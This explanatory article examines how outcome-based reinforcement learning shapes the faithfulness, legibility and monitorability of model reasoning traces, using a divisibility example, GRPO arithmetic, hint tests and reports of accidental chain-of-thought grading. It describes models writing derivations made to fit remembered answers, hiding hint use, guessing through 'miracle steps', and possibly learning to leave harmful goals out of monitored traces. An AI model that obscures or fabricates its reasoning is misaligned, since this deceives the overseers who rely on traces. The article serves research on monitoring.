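# How outcome-based reinforcement learning changes the faithfulness and legibility of reasoning traces

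## Reading a model's reasoning to see how it solved a benchmark item

A reasoning trace, which many researchers call a chain of thought, is the text that a large language model writes after it receives a problem and before it gives its final answer. Some models, called reasoning models, write a long trace for nearly every hard problem. Developers train most of them with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times and a reward makes the successful attempts more likely in future. In the best-known published recipes, that reward depends only on the final answer.

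Engineers read reasoning traces to find bugs, and safety researchers search them for signs of cheating. People who test AI systems can also read them to try to learn how a model reached its answers, which a test score doesn't show. Whether a trace shows this depends on how training has changed the text.

### One item, several routes

A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems, called items, with a rule for scoring them. The score is usually the percentage of items on which the model's final answer matches the answer key. FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, works this way. Its items range from advanced undergraduate exercises to early-career research problems, and according to Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, each has a short answer, typically an integer or a symbolic real number. *Measuring what Matters* (2025),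 a review of benchmarks, reports that 81.3% of those it covers score by exact match with a key, and 40.7% use no other method.

The trouble with this is easiest to see on a small item, such as "How many positive integers below 1,000 are divisible by 7 but not by 11?" The intended method is the solution the item's author has in mind. Here, the first step is to divide 999 by 7, which gives 142.7, so there are 142 multiples of 7 below 1,000. Numbers divisible by both 7 and 11 are multiples of 77, and 999 ÷ 77 is 12.97, so 12 of the 142 are excluded, leaving 130.

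A model that answers 130 may have solved the problem this way. It may also have seen the problem and its answer on a web page during training and reproduced the number. Or it may have made an educated guess. One number in seven is a multiple of 7, and one in eleven of those is excluded, so the count is about 1,000 × 1/7 × 10/11 = 129.87. Rounding up gives the right answer, but this method doesn't guarantee it.

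An answer key cannot separate these cases. A trace might. If the model used the intended method, it could write something like this:

> 999/7 = 142.7, so 142 multiples of 7. Divisible by both means divisible by 77. 999/77 = 12.97, so 12. 142 − 12 = 130. Check: 7 × 142 = 994, 77 × 12 = 924, both fine.

If it recalled a published answer:

> Divisible by 7 but not 11, under 1000. I've seen this one, the answer is 130.

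And if it guessed:

> Roughly 143 multiples of 7, lose about one in eleven, so 129.9 or so. It has to be a whole number. 130.

Each of these earns full marks, but lowering the limit from 1,000 to 700 makes their answers differ. The correct count is then 99 − 9 = 90, the estimate of 90.9 rounds to 91, and a memorized 130 is wrong. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Mirzadeh and colleagues that applied this kind of test to GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, by replacing its fixed questions with many controlled variants. But the test needs items with numbers that can be changed, and a good variant of a research-level problem may take an expert nearly as much effort to write as the original did, so reading the trace looks like less work.

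Nwadike and colleagues also name two ways a model can answer a reasoning question without reasoning. Memorisation is near-exact reproduction of text the model has already seen. Comprehension is the use of learned associations that suffice to pick the right answer without any chain of steps. They define reasoning as a search in which the choice of each step and the decision to stop both depend on the results of earlier steps. If the test items themselves leaked into the training data, a reasoning test becomes a memory test. The effect of a milder leak is harder to judge. They suggest that a model that has seen three GSM8K-style questions may have to reason through the fourth, whereas one that has seen ten thousand may answer the next by something like muscle memory.

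A model that had practiced ten thousand "divisible by this but not by that" exercises would write out the intended steps for the 7-and-11 item perfectly, but arguably it would not be solving a problem. Whether that counts as the intended method depends on whether the item's author wanted to measure drill or problem solving. The trace would look the same whether the model was repeating a drill or solving a problem.

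### What examiners already worked out

Educational testers faced this difficulty long before language model researchers did. Their standard reference is *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which the American professional bodies for educational research (AERA), psychology (APA) and educational measurement (NCME) have published jointly since 1966. The 2014 edition treats validity as a property of an interpretation of a score, not of the test itself. For example, a mathematics score might be good evidence that a pupil is ready for the next course but poor evidence that the pupil reasons well.

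The Standards list five sources of evidence for an interpretation: the test's content, its internal structure, its relations to other measures, the consequences of its use, and test takers' response processes. Response-process evidence concerns how test takers arrived at their answers and whether that fits what the test claims to measure. In an example close to the one above, if a test claims to assess mathematical reasoning, somebody has to find out whether test takers reason about the material or follow a standard algorithm that happens to work on those particular items. NAGB's *Evidence based on Response Processes*, slide notes from the board that oversees the main US national school assessment, says even more plainly that test takers might instead just be recalling something from memory.

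To find out how someone solved a test item, examiners can question them about their strategies, keep successive drafts, or record eye movements and response times. In a think-aloud study, a test taker voices their thoughts while working on an item, and a researcher records and codes what they say. Researchers in this field don't generally treat these verbal reports as transcripts of thought. Leighton and Lehman (2020), in *Think-aloud Interviews and Cognitive Labs*, teach the method as a way to study problem solving, and part of their course covers how collecting verbal reports can bias them.

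Response times can give some evidence of how people answered test questions without asking them to explain their thinking. Padilla and Benítez (2014), in *Validity evidence based on response processes*, describe a check on a Massachusetts test of adult reading and mathematics. The test's developers listed explanations that would undermine their interpretation of the scores, such as people guessing without reading the questions or running out of time. They then measured how long people took and could largely reject those explanations.

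Such checks are rare, though. Padilla and Benítez cite a survey of validity papers in which only 1.8% examined response processes, and their own search found 63 studies since 1999. Zumbo, Maddox and Care add that assessment researchers do not agree even on what counts as response-process data. AI testers can therefore take a good question from this field, but little established practice.

The Standards also allow that for some purposes only the correct solution matters, since a mathematical problem may be solved in several legitimate ways. Someone who wants a machine that outputs correct integers can ignore the trace of the 7-and-11 item and check more items instead. Anyone who reads the score as a measure of mathematical reasoning has to justify that reading, and Nwadike and colleagues point out that developers routinely present benchmark accuracy this way.

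### From test takers to models

In *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review for psychologists who study language models, Lin (2025) applies the idea of response-process evidence to these models. Lin defines this as evidence that the mechanism behind an output matches the one assumed in interpreting the score. The typical failure is "mechanistic substitution", where a different process produces the expected output. Lin compares this to Clever Hans, the horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to its handler's involuntary movements.

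The same review describes how LLaMA2-70B, an older model from Meta, did badly on most of a battery of tests about other people's beliefs but beat both GPT-4 and the human participants on the difficult one, recognising a faux pas. The model had a fixed tendency to treat characters as ignorant, which happened to be the right answer on that test. When the researchers rewrote the stories so that a character plainly did know, the model failed to adjust.

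Two other guides for this kind of research also call for response-process evidence. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) requires it whenever the model itself is under evaluation, but not when the model is only a tool for, say, coding interview data. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) calls this procedural validity and warns against treating human-like output as proof of human-like thinking.

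A trace is like a think-aloud record that is available for every item without extra work. It is better than speech in one respect, because every word the model writes becomes input for the next one and is therefore part of the work, whereas a person can solve the 7-and-11 item in silence. Nwadike and colleagues base their argument on this. A single pass through the network has a fixed depth and cannot run a search of open-ended length, but a model that writes down intermediate results can take as many steps as the problem needs. On a hard enough problem, some of the computation has to go through the text.

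A model can reach the right answer through an invalid reasoning trace. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, tested this on iGSM, a synthetic set of school word problems. The program that generates each problem stores all its quantities and dependencies, so a checker can verify a trace line by line. They trained a small model, with 124 million parameters, on correct traces only. On problems of the length it had trained on, right answers and valid traces nearly always occurred together. On the hardest problems, which were longer than any in training, 31.6% of the right answers came with an invalid trace. More than half of those invalid traces had no syntax or arithmetic errors but used the wrong quantities in some step, so a reader skimming for arithmetic slips would miss the fault.

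In a second experiment, the team scrambled a tenth of the training text. The resulting model did as well as the original (60.1% against 58.0% on the longest problems), but none of its traces passed the checker. Both models were tiny and trained on one artificial task, without reinforcement learning. Puduppully and colleagues also say that a model may reason usefully inside the network even when its trace is invalid. Still, a correct answer is weak evidence that the steps before it are sound, even when every training example was sound.

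### Fourteen mathematicians read o3-mini

For Epoch AI's *Beyond benchmark scores*, Ho, Denain and Glazer (2025) asked fourteen mathematicians to go through 29 traces that OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini had written on FrontierMath problems at its high-effort setting. Thirteen of the 29 ended in a correct answer.

The model was unlikely to have recalled published answers, because experts wrote the problems for the benchmark and only twelve are public. This guarantee is slightly weaker for OpenAI's models, because OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to a subset of it, as Epoch AI discloses. The mathematicians did find that the model's reasoning drew on a great deal of mathematical knowledge. They gave it at least 3 out of 5 for bringing in relevant results on about 66% of the traces, even where a problem's author had deliberately disguised the technique it needed.

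They also found educated guessing. In one trace, the model arrived informally at a correct conjecture, applied it without trying to prove it, and got the right answer. Ho and colleagues call this "cheesing", and it resembles rounding 129.87 up to 130, but on research-level problems. It is possible because the answer key contains only a number or a formula, although the problem writers tried to make the problems guessproof. The mathematicians found cheesing in a substantial minority of the correct solutions.

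The traces also contained details about the model's errors that the score of 13 out of 29 does not reflect. One wrong answer, on a problem about partitions, was missing only a final summation, but it received the same zero as a hopeless attempt. Around three quarters of the traces contained hallucinations, often a misremembered term or formula.

The figure of 13 out of 29 is also not a FrontierMath score. OpenAI ran the evaluation with its own software around the model, and Epoch AI received only some of the traces. In a comment on the LessWrong post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, Glazer said o3-mini scored 11% in Epoch AI's own run.

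The larger gap is that Ho and colleagues took the traces at face value. They acknowledged that the text may not be faithful, meaning it may not reflect what produced the answer, but set that question aside. This probably weakens some of their findings more than others. It is hard to see why a model would write down an unproved conjecture if it had a proof. A full and tidy derivation is more suspect, since a model could in principle write one to fit an answer it already had.

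### Raw traces and summaries

The study depended on OpenAI sharing raw, unsummarised traces, which Ho and colleagues say they usually cannot get. Developers of closed models often show users a shorter, cleaner summary of the trace, typically written by a model. Anyone can download an open-weight model such as DeepSeek-R1, run it and read the full trace.

The difference between a raw trace and a summary matters a lot to anyone who wants to know how a model solved an item. For example, a trace for the 7-and-11 item might be summarized as "Counted the multiples of 7 and removed those divisible by 11." This fits the exact count, but it fits the rounded estimate almost as well, because summaries tend to drop details like the decimal places that would reveal the estimate. Summaries also hide how messy a trace is. In one raw o3-mini trace, the model repeatedly announced that it was done and occasionally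 rechecked the arithmetic. A summary would most likely have reduced this to a line about verifying the result, misleading readers about the original's legibility, meaning how easily a person could follow it.

Even the raw trace differs from a pupil's think-aloud record, because the model was trained in a way that no pupil is. Outcome-based reinforcement learning roughly amounts to giving a model the same kind of problem over and over, rewarding right answers and ignoring the reasoning. This may make misleading traces less likely, since the model is not rewarded for a trace that looks good. But the reward also does nothing to keep the trace accurate or even readable. It is therefore an open question whether training that rewards only answers makes a trace better or worse evidence of how a model solved an item.

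## How rewarding only the final answer shapes the reasoning before it

Outcome-based reinforcement learning, or outcome RL, repeats one loop many thousands of times. The model writes several attempts at a problem, called rollouts, and a program rewards each one based on whether its answer matches the key. The training software then makes rollouts with rewards above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely.

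The best-documented large example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone, starting from a base model (a network that has only learned to predict text). *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that each training step used 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 steps. A mathematics answer received a reward of 1 if it matched the reference answer and 0 otherwise, and programs had to pass test cases. DeepSeek left out proofs because their correctness is hard to check, but included 22,000 science questions with four to eight options each, where a blind guess receives full reward between an eighth and a quarter of the time. During training, the model's score on the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

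### Four rollouts on the divisibility item

DeepSeek's algorithm is called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It gives each rollout a number called its advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

r_i is the reward of rollout i, G is the number of rollouts in the group, and std is the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are. The answer to the 7-and-11 item from the previous section is 130. Suppose a model writes four rollouts on that item.

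| Rollout | Trace | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, English | 999/7 = 142.7, so 142 multiples of 7. 999/77 = 12.97, so 12 to remove. 142 − 12 = 130. | 130 | 1 | +0.58 |
| 2, mixed languages | 999/7 = 142.7, 所以 142 个. Multiples of 77: 12 个. 142 − 12 = 130. | 130 | 1 | +0.58 |
| 3, stray nonsense | 142 multiples of 7. Lantern parchment overlap. 12 are multiples of 77. 130. | 130 | 1 | +0.58 |
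| 4, clear but wrong | There are 142 multiples of 7 below 1,000. There are 90 multiples of 11. Removing them leaves 142 − 90 = 52. | 52 | 0 | −1.73 |

The mean reward is 0.75. Three rewards are 0.25 above it and one is 0.75 below, so the standard deviation is √((3 × 0.25² + 0.75²)/4) = 0.433. Dividing each reward's difference from the mean by 0.433 gives +0.58 for each correct rollout and −1.73 for the wrong one. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) uses this version of the standard deviation, which divides by four. The other common convention divides by three, which gives +0.5 and −1.5 and does not affect what follows.

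Training makes the text of the first three rollouts more likely and the text of the fourth less likely, in proportion to these numbers. It does this token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one), and every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. So the Chinese words in rollout 2 and the nonsense in rollout 3 are reinforced as strongly as the correct division. Rollout 4 is readable and its first two sentences are true, but all of it becomes less likely. A rollout that rounded 129.87 up to 130, or remembered the number from a web page, would also have received +0.58. No term in the formula depends on whether the trace is honest or readable.

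The four advantages add up to zero, so if all four rollouts had opened with the same odd phrase, the three pushes up and the one push down would have cancelled. Over many groups, the pushes also roughly cancel for any habit that is equally common in right and wrong rollouts, so nonsense doesn't necessarily build up with every correct answer. Useless text can still become more common by chance, or because it tends to appear alongside something that helps.

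DeepSeek's objective also penalizes the model for drifting from a reference copy, but DeepSeek replaced that copy with the latest version of the model every 400 steps. The penalty therefore slows the change in the traces but does little to keep them close to the ordinary English the base model started with.

Dividing by the standard deviation can give a lucky guess a large advantage. According to the same textbook, advantages are larger on questions that nearly all rollouts get right or nearly all get wrong. In R1-Zero's groups of 16, if 15 rollouts are correct, each of them gets only +0.26. If only one is correct, it gets √15, or about +3.87, the largest advantage possible in a group of that size. On a problem that the model fails 15 times out of 16, the one success is fairly likely to be a lucky guess.

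Credit assignment is the problem of working out which steps earned a reward. In *InT*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, find the first mistake in each failed rollout, and more than 60% of these mistakes came after the fiftieth step. In those rollouts, outcome RL discourages at least fifty sound steps along with the mistake. *Hidden States Know Where Reasoning Diverges* (2026) describes the same problem, in which every token gets the same signal even if a single bad step derailed a good attempt.

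Yang and colleagues then took problems that a small model from Alibaba's open Qwen family had failed in all 128 attempts. They let the model compare its failed trace with a reference solution and rewrite only the first wrong step. The model succeeded 1.56% of the time when it continued from the rewritten step, against 0.07% when it continued from its own mistake. The success rate was still tiny, and the model had seen the solution when it rewrote the step, although the team discarded any rewrite that contained the final answer. But a 22-fold gain from changing one step suggests that quite a lot of what outcome RL punishes in a failed trace was fine.

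### Right answers from unsound steps

If lucky and sound traces earn the same reward, a model trained with outcome reward should keep producing both. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model with outcome reward. Four annotators then read its solutions to competition problems and sorted those with correct answers but faulty reasoning into six types. The most common type, with 34 cases, was an unchecked algebraic step that happened to be harmless, such as dividing by x without making sure that x isn't zero.

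Another 21 cases contained a "miracle step". In one, the problem asked for all pairs of functions that satisfy an equation. The model tried two pairs, found neither worked, and then wrote down the correct pair with no derivation. It checked the pair for n = 1 and declared the problem solved.

To see where such steps come from, Mang and colleagues had the model answer without a trace and collected its 64 most likely answers. These included the right answer for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. They included it for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of those with other faults. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 random guesses would include the right one only about 6% of the time. Mang and colleagues think memorisation from pretraining contributes, though having the answer among 64 candidates is much weaker than knowing it.

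They also trained a model with a reward that scores the whole trace against a rubric written for each problem, and this produced 71% fewer miracle steps than outcome RL did. The comparison shows that a different reward can reduce miracle steps that outcome RL leaves in place, but not that outcome RL made them more common than they were in the base model.

How often correct answers rest on bad reasoning depends a lot on the problems and on the strictness of the reader:

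- In *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), human checkers went through 146 answer-finding problems. The models got 80.1% of the answers right, but only 49.6% of the right answers came with sound reasoning. In one group of 31 problems there were 13 right answers, none of them soundly reasoned.
- In *Beyond Correctness* (2025), the judge was Claude, Anthropic's model, and it found flawed reasoning in 26.28% of the correct responses from Qwen2.5-Math-7B.
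- Mang and colleagues gave stronger models 32 questions that their own model had only ever got right by faulty reasoning. GPT-5 had faulty reasoning behind 4 of its 29 correct answers, and o4-mini behind 12 of 25. Because of how they picked the questions, these rates are probably higher than usual.

*The Policy Cliff* (2025) describes how a model could retrieve or guess the answer first and then write a plausible derivation for it. This earns the same outcome reward as a real derivation. For someone who reads traces as evidence, it is worse than a visible miracle step, because a reader can notice when an answer appears from nowhere. The paper's point is an argument about what the reward permits, not an observation of a model doing this.

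Still, the model gets no extra reward for forging its reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) counts this as an advantage of outcome-based RL, which puts no pressure on the reasoning except to help reach a correct answer. But the paper also warns that reasoning may become less legible as developers use more computing power for this training. Earlier models learned almost entirely from material that people had written or judged, which kept their text readable, and outcome-based RL doesn't have that property.

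### When the reward does produce step-by-step reasoning

A model must write out some of its steps to solve a new problem that is too long for one pass through the network. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) prove when a very simple transformer (the type of network behind current language models) learns such steps through outcome RL.

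In the chain identification task, eight points might form two chains, 3→7→2→5 and 8→1→6→4. The prompt lists the six arrows in scrambled order and gives a starting point, such as 3. The model must output the end of the chain containing that point, here 5. It may write other points first, but it stops as soon as it writes either end point, 5 or 4. The reward is 1 for the correct end and 0 for the other.

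Under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, no transformer of a fixed depth can reliably find the end of a chain in a single step once the chains are long enough. A transformer with just one layer can do it if it writes out the intermediate points, following the arrows from 7 to 2 to 5, for example. Ran-Milo and colleagues also construct a model that mostly steps backwards and occasionally forwards. It can wander along its chain for an arbitrarily long time, but it nearly always stops at the right end, so it earns almost full reward, as the direct model does.

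Which of the two does training find? That depends on the training problems. Write n for the length of a chain, and suppose that a fixed share c of the problems start within some constant number of steps of the end. Then training reaches a model that moves forward along the chain with probability at least 1 − ε at every step, wherever the start is, and it does so in a time of order n²/(cε²). (The proof also requires all the other problems to be long ones, but the team's experiments suggest that this isn't really necessary.)

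If no problem starts within a certain fraction of the chain's length from its end, training barely changes the model's rollouts up to a time that grows exponentially with n.

An untrained model sometimes jumps from one chain to the other. If it starts far from the end, these jumps usually add up, so it reaches the right end about half the time whatever its early steps were. The reward then carries almost no information about those steps. If it starts one or two steps from the end, a forward step often leads straight to the reward.

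The pattern also held in a more realistic test, where Ran-Milo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on systems of arithmetic equations. On problems of the hardest level, 15, a model trained only on that level scored 52.9%, one trained on a mixture of levels 1 to 15 scored 96.2%, and one trained only on levels 1 to 10 scored 91.6%. The researchers then trained on a restricted version with a single chain of dependencies and had a language model annotate 100 correct solutions. In 98 of them, the trace followed the natural procedure of working back along the chain to find what the answer depends on and then computing forwards.

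This is probably the best theoretical reason to expect outcome RL to produce traces that the model uses to reach its answer, but the proof relies on strong assumptions. Its transformer has one layer and starts with a slight preference for moving forward, which training amplifies. It can also write only the names of points. A model with that vocabulary can't switch languages or write gibberish, so the theorem doesn't show whether a person could read the trace of a model with a full vocabulary.

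### Other things that shape a trace

R1-Zero is close to a pure case of outcome RL, but it also received an equally weighted reward for putting its reasoning inside a pair of marker tags. Its responses were capped at 32,768 tokens, later raised to 65,536, and an attempt that hit the cap before reaching an answer presumably earned no accuracy reward.

Before the main reinforcement learning of DeepSeek-R1, its model for general use, DeepSeek trained the model to imitate several thousand worked examples, a step called supervised fine-tuning. The examples began as reasoning traces written by R1-Zero. DeepSeek kept the traces that had correct answers and a readable format, and human annotators rewrote some of them in a more natural, conversational style. A language model then rewrote the rest to match, instructed to translate any mixed-language reasoning into the language of the question, and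 people checked the results.

R1 tends to reason as "I" because annotators introduced that style, whereas R1-Zero more often wrote "we" or used no first person at all. DeepSeek says it chose the style mainly for product reasons, since users find such reasoning more engaging. It also concedes that the style may lead users to trust the model more than they should, and says that the vivid patterns, which make a trace sound most like a person thinking aloud, mostly reflect its own engineering.

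Accuracy fell at first with the change in style. The first model trained on the examples scored 59.0% on the 2024 AIME, against 77.9% for R1-Zero. DeepSeek attributes the drop to the small number of examples. After further training, the final R1 reached 79.8%.

Several later rewards also applied to the trace, including one for keeping to a single language. For general requests, a reward model (a network trained to score responses) scored helpfulness from the final summary alone, a choice DeepSeek made to interfere less with the reasoning. But the reward model for safety scored the whole response, including the trace. So at least some of what R1 writes in its traces, or leaves out, may result from a reward for looking safe.

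An odd or reassuring feature of an R1 trace could have any of these causes, and comparing the trace with R1-Zero's is one of the few ways to narrow them down. For closed models, outsiders usually have no such counterpart to compare.

### Rewarding the trace itself

Max Kaufmann and three colleagues (2026) offer a way to predict which of these pressures harm a reader and which don't. They divide the reward into a part that depends only on the final output and a part that depends only on the text of the trace. The output reward shapes the computation that the model does by writing, because that computation has to lead to a good answer, while the trace reward shapes only the words. The reader is harmed when the two rewards are "in conflict", meaning that no wording that earns the trace reward can also describe the computation that earns the output reward.

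The divisibility item shows the difference between orthogonal and conflicting rewards. Suppose a developer takes away reward whenever a trace contains words like "roughly". A model that counts the multiples exactly is unaffected, because it doesn't need such words. Kaufmann and colleagues would call the rewards for the answer and the trace orthogonal here, as they would if the rule required the trace to be in capital letters. For a model that gets to 130 by rounding 129.87, the two rewards conflict, and the easiest way to earn both is to keep rounding without mentioning it.

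They use a third label, "aligned", for cases where writing text that scores well on the trace reward also improves the answer. Rewarding logically sound steps would be the standard example.

They tested this by training models on two tasks, tracking a series of coin flips and inserting a backdoor (a hidden weakness) into a program. They measured monitorability, which is how well a reader of the trace can detect a given fact about what the model is doing. Monitorability fell sharply when rewards were in conflict. In the coin task, for example, a penalty on length led the model to use abbreviations that no longer showed clearly what it was reasoning about. Monitorability stayed high when rewards were orthogonal or aligned. Rewards in conflict were also much harder to optimise, which suggests that it takes a lot of pressure to stop the models from reasoning in the open.

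The framework assumes that the trace is transparent to begin with and that important computation happens in it. Its labels are harder to apply when a model can already produce the answer without writing. For example, the rubric reward of Mang and colleagues looks aligned on a problem whose answer the model can derive. But if the model has memorised the answer, a derivation added afterwards would also score well. Both derivations would satisfy a mathematician who checks the steps, but only the first would show how the model got its answer.

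Developers can also put pressure on traces without meaning to. In May 2026 OpenAI disclosed that, during part of the reinforcement learning of several recent models, the language models grading the rollouts could see the traces. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the rollouts. OpenAI found the problem by building a system to detect such mistakes and running it over past training. OpenAI shared a draft of its report with Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, which published its own assessment, *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*.

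OpenAI concluded that the accident probably did little damage. Seeing the traces made no easily measurable difference to the graders' scores, and a general measure of monitorability stayed about level through the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training of another model, GPT-5.4 Instant, with the same result, but it didn't do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking. In further experiments, it deliberately graded traces to see when they would become misleading. Nearly all of these experiments had more affected rollouts than the training of any released model, and the properties OpenAI examined didn't change much.

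Redwood Research mostly agrees, and its reviewer writes that the evidence removed about 80% of the concern the news would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern is about rare statements. If a model mentioned a harmful goal in one of every thousand affected traces, and the grader marked it down only then, the penalty would apply to about 15 rollouts in every million. The model might learn to leave the goal out of its traces while the general monitorability score stayed the same. The reviewer puts the chance that training suppressed something of this sort at around 3%, and notes that even a small fraction of one of these large runs may involve more reinforcement learning than most published experiments on the question.

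According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed about 8% of traces to the reward function when Anthropic trained Claude Mythos. The error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier, smaller error of the same kind had already affected Opus 4.6.

Redwood Research's reviewer suspects that two other pressures may well matter more than OpenAI's accident. The first is that OpenAI sometimes trains new models on text from older ones, so a model may inherit flaws in its predecessor's traces. The second is spillover, where rewards on the final output also change the trace, even though no grader reads it. A model that learns to sound certain in its answers might also sound certain in its traces, and a benchmark reader looking for signs of rounding and guesswork would then find fewer of them.

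## Faithful, monitorable, legible: what each word means and how it is measured

A reasoning trace is faithful if it reflects what produced the answer, monitorable if a reader can use it to detect a given fact about the model's behaviour, and legible if a reader can follow it easily. These properties are easy to confuse because a clear and honest solution has all of them.

Before reasoning models existed, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, made a related distinction between faithfulness and plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. In their example, a judge receives a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. They say the worst case may be an explanation that is convincing but doesn't reflect how the program reached its prediction.

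They also argue that people can't judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so wouldn't need the explanation. Readers can judge only whether it is plausible. The fourteen mathematicians who read o3-mini's traces had the same limitation despite their expertise. They could establish that a step was wrong or that the model never proved a conjecture, but not that the steps they read had produced the answer.

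Jacovi and Goldberg don't expect any explanation to be perfectly faithful. An explanation approximates what the model did, so it loses information, and a determined critic can always find a case where it fails. They therefore want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness and ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a particular use.

### Four traces for the same item

The four traces below, all for the divisibility item, are invented, and so is the last column. For a real model, nobody could look up the information in that column directly.

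| Name | Trace | How the model got 130 |
|---|---|---|
| Made to fit | There are 142 multiples of 7 below 1,000. Of these, 12 are also multiples of 11. 142 − 12 = 130. | It remembered 130 from a web page and wrote steps that lead there. |
| Kettle | Kettle seven, tern. Kettle seventy-seven, wick. Tern sheds wick. | It counted 142 and 12, used "tern" for 142 and "wick" for 12, and subtracted. |
| One line | 142 − 12 = 130. | It worked out 142 and 12 without writing anything, then subtracted. |
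| Full working | 999/7 = 142.7, so 142. 999/77 = 12.97, so 12. 142 − 12 = 130. | It did these steps in this order. |

The made-to-fit trace is legible and every statement in it is true, but it misrepresents how the model reached its answer. The kettle trace is useless to a human reader, but the model depends on it. Replacing "wick" with the model's word for 13 would change the answer to 129. Text that the answer depends on is often called load-bearing.

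Only the full working is both faithful and clear. The one-line trace is faithful, because the model did do the subtraction, but it is incomplete, because a reader can't tell whether the model found 12 by dividing or remembered it.

Whether a trace is monitorable depends on what the reader wants to know. The one-line trace shows that the model subtracted the overlap, but not how it found the overlap. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, distinguishes two kinds of monitorability. Process monitorability is the ability to identify the complete steps a model took, such as the chain of lemmas behind a proof. Intervention monitorability is the ability to identify a property of the model's behaviour, such as whether it is fabricating an answer. Checking whether a model used the intended method on a benchmark item requires process monitorability, but the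 best-known tests come closer to measuring intervention monitorability.

### The hint test

The hint test checks whether a trace mentions a cue that changed the answer. It goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, which Miles Turpin and three colleagues published in 2023. According to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), they added text to prompts to suggest a particular answer. The models' answers shifted towards the suggestion, but their reasoning didn't mention it.

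*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) describes a typical procedure. The tester asks a multiple-choice question and records the answer, then asks it again with a hint towards another option, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours C. If the answer doesn't change to the hinted option, the tester drops the case. If it does, the tester (usually another language model) checks whether the trace acknowledges the hint.

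Suppose the divisibility item offers 129, 130 and 142 as options, and the model picks 130 without a hint. When the prompt claims that a professor favours 142, the model picks 142 and writes, "There are 142 multiples of 7 below 1,000, so the answer is 142." A reader would conclude that the model forgot to exclude multiples of 11, but it changed its answer because of the professor. The trace fails the test because it doesn't mention the professor.

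Testers have used many other cues, such as putting the answer in hidden metadata or marking the favoured option with black squares. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) uses grading code that gives the answer away as one cue. For mathematics problems without options, the researchers had GPT-4o mini invent a plausible wrong answer, then told the model being tested that it had bought this answer on the dark web.

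When Zaman and Srivastava ran the test on three small models, at least 80% of the hint-following traces failed it in every setting. But they dispute the usual conclusion that these traces are unfaithful. A trace is a short account of a very large computation, so it may leave out the professor and still reflect much of what happened, as the one-line trace does.

To test this, Zaman and Srivastava sampled 128 responses per question and estimated the chance that at least one of several hint-following responses would mention the hint. With 16 responses and the professor hint, the chance was close to 90% for Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, but below 50% for the other two models. For the metadata and black-square hints, it barely rose with more responses. They think the professor result points to incompleteness. Either way, the hint may be missing from the trace when a benchmark run provides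 only one.

Their figures are also rough, because the model that judged whether a trace mentioned the hint was right in only 36% of the cases it flagged and found only 31% of the real mentions.

The bigger limitation for benchmark readers is that the hint test covers only cues that a tester can put into a prompt. A memorised answer is in the model itself, and there is usually no copy of the model without the memory to compare it with. A model could acknowledge every hint and still, whenever it recognised a benchmark question, write a trace to fit the answer it remembered.

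### Scoring the reader with g-mean²

Accuracy is a bad measure of how well a reader detects hint use. If a model used a hint in 10 of 100 traces, a reader who always answers "no hint" is right 90% of the time and catches nothing. The 2026 study by Xiong and colleagues uses a score called g-mean² instead, which they take from a 2025 paper by Guan and colleagues, *Monitoring Monitorability*:

g-mean² = (share of hint uses the reader catches) × (share of non-uses the reader correctly clears)

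A reader who catches 80% of the hint uses and clears 80% of the non-uses scores 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. A reader who always answers "no hint" scores 0 × 1 = 0. Flagging a random share q of the traces scores q(1 − q), which is largest when q is one half, so the best a guesser can do is flip a coin and score 0.25. A score of 0.3 is barely better than that.

The published calculation also adjusts for responses that would have ended in the hinted answer anyway. Suppose a model gives the hinted answer 50% of the time with the hint and 10% of the time without it. The hint then accounts for 40 of every 50 hinted answers, or 80%. The formula divides the share of hinted answers that the reader flags by this 80% and caps the result at 100%, so a reader who flags 60% of them scores 75%.

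This correction is fair to careful readers, but it also raises guessers' scores. In the same example, a coin-flipper's catch rate becomes 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and its score rises to about 0.31. If the hint accounts for half of the hinted answers or fewer, the coin-flipper scores 0.5. So chance level is 0.25 for the simple product, but it is 0.25 for the corrected score only when the hint accounts for every hinted answer.

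The calculation also skips any item on which the hint had no effect. With only four responses per prompt under the hint, as in that study, an item can appear to respond to the hint by chance. Beam's developers sampled 30 responses with the intervention and 30 without. They used some to choose the items and the rest to score them, because choosing and scoring on the same responses would favour items where noise had exaggerated the effect.

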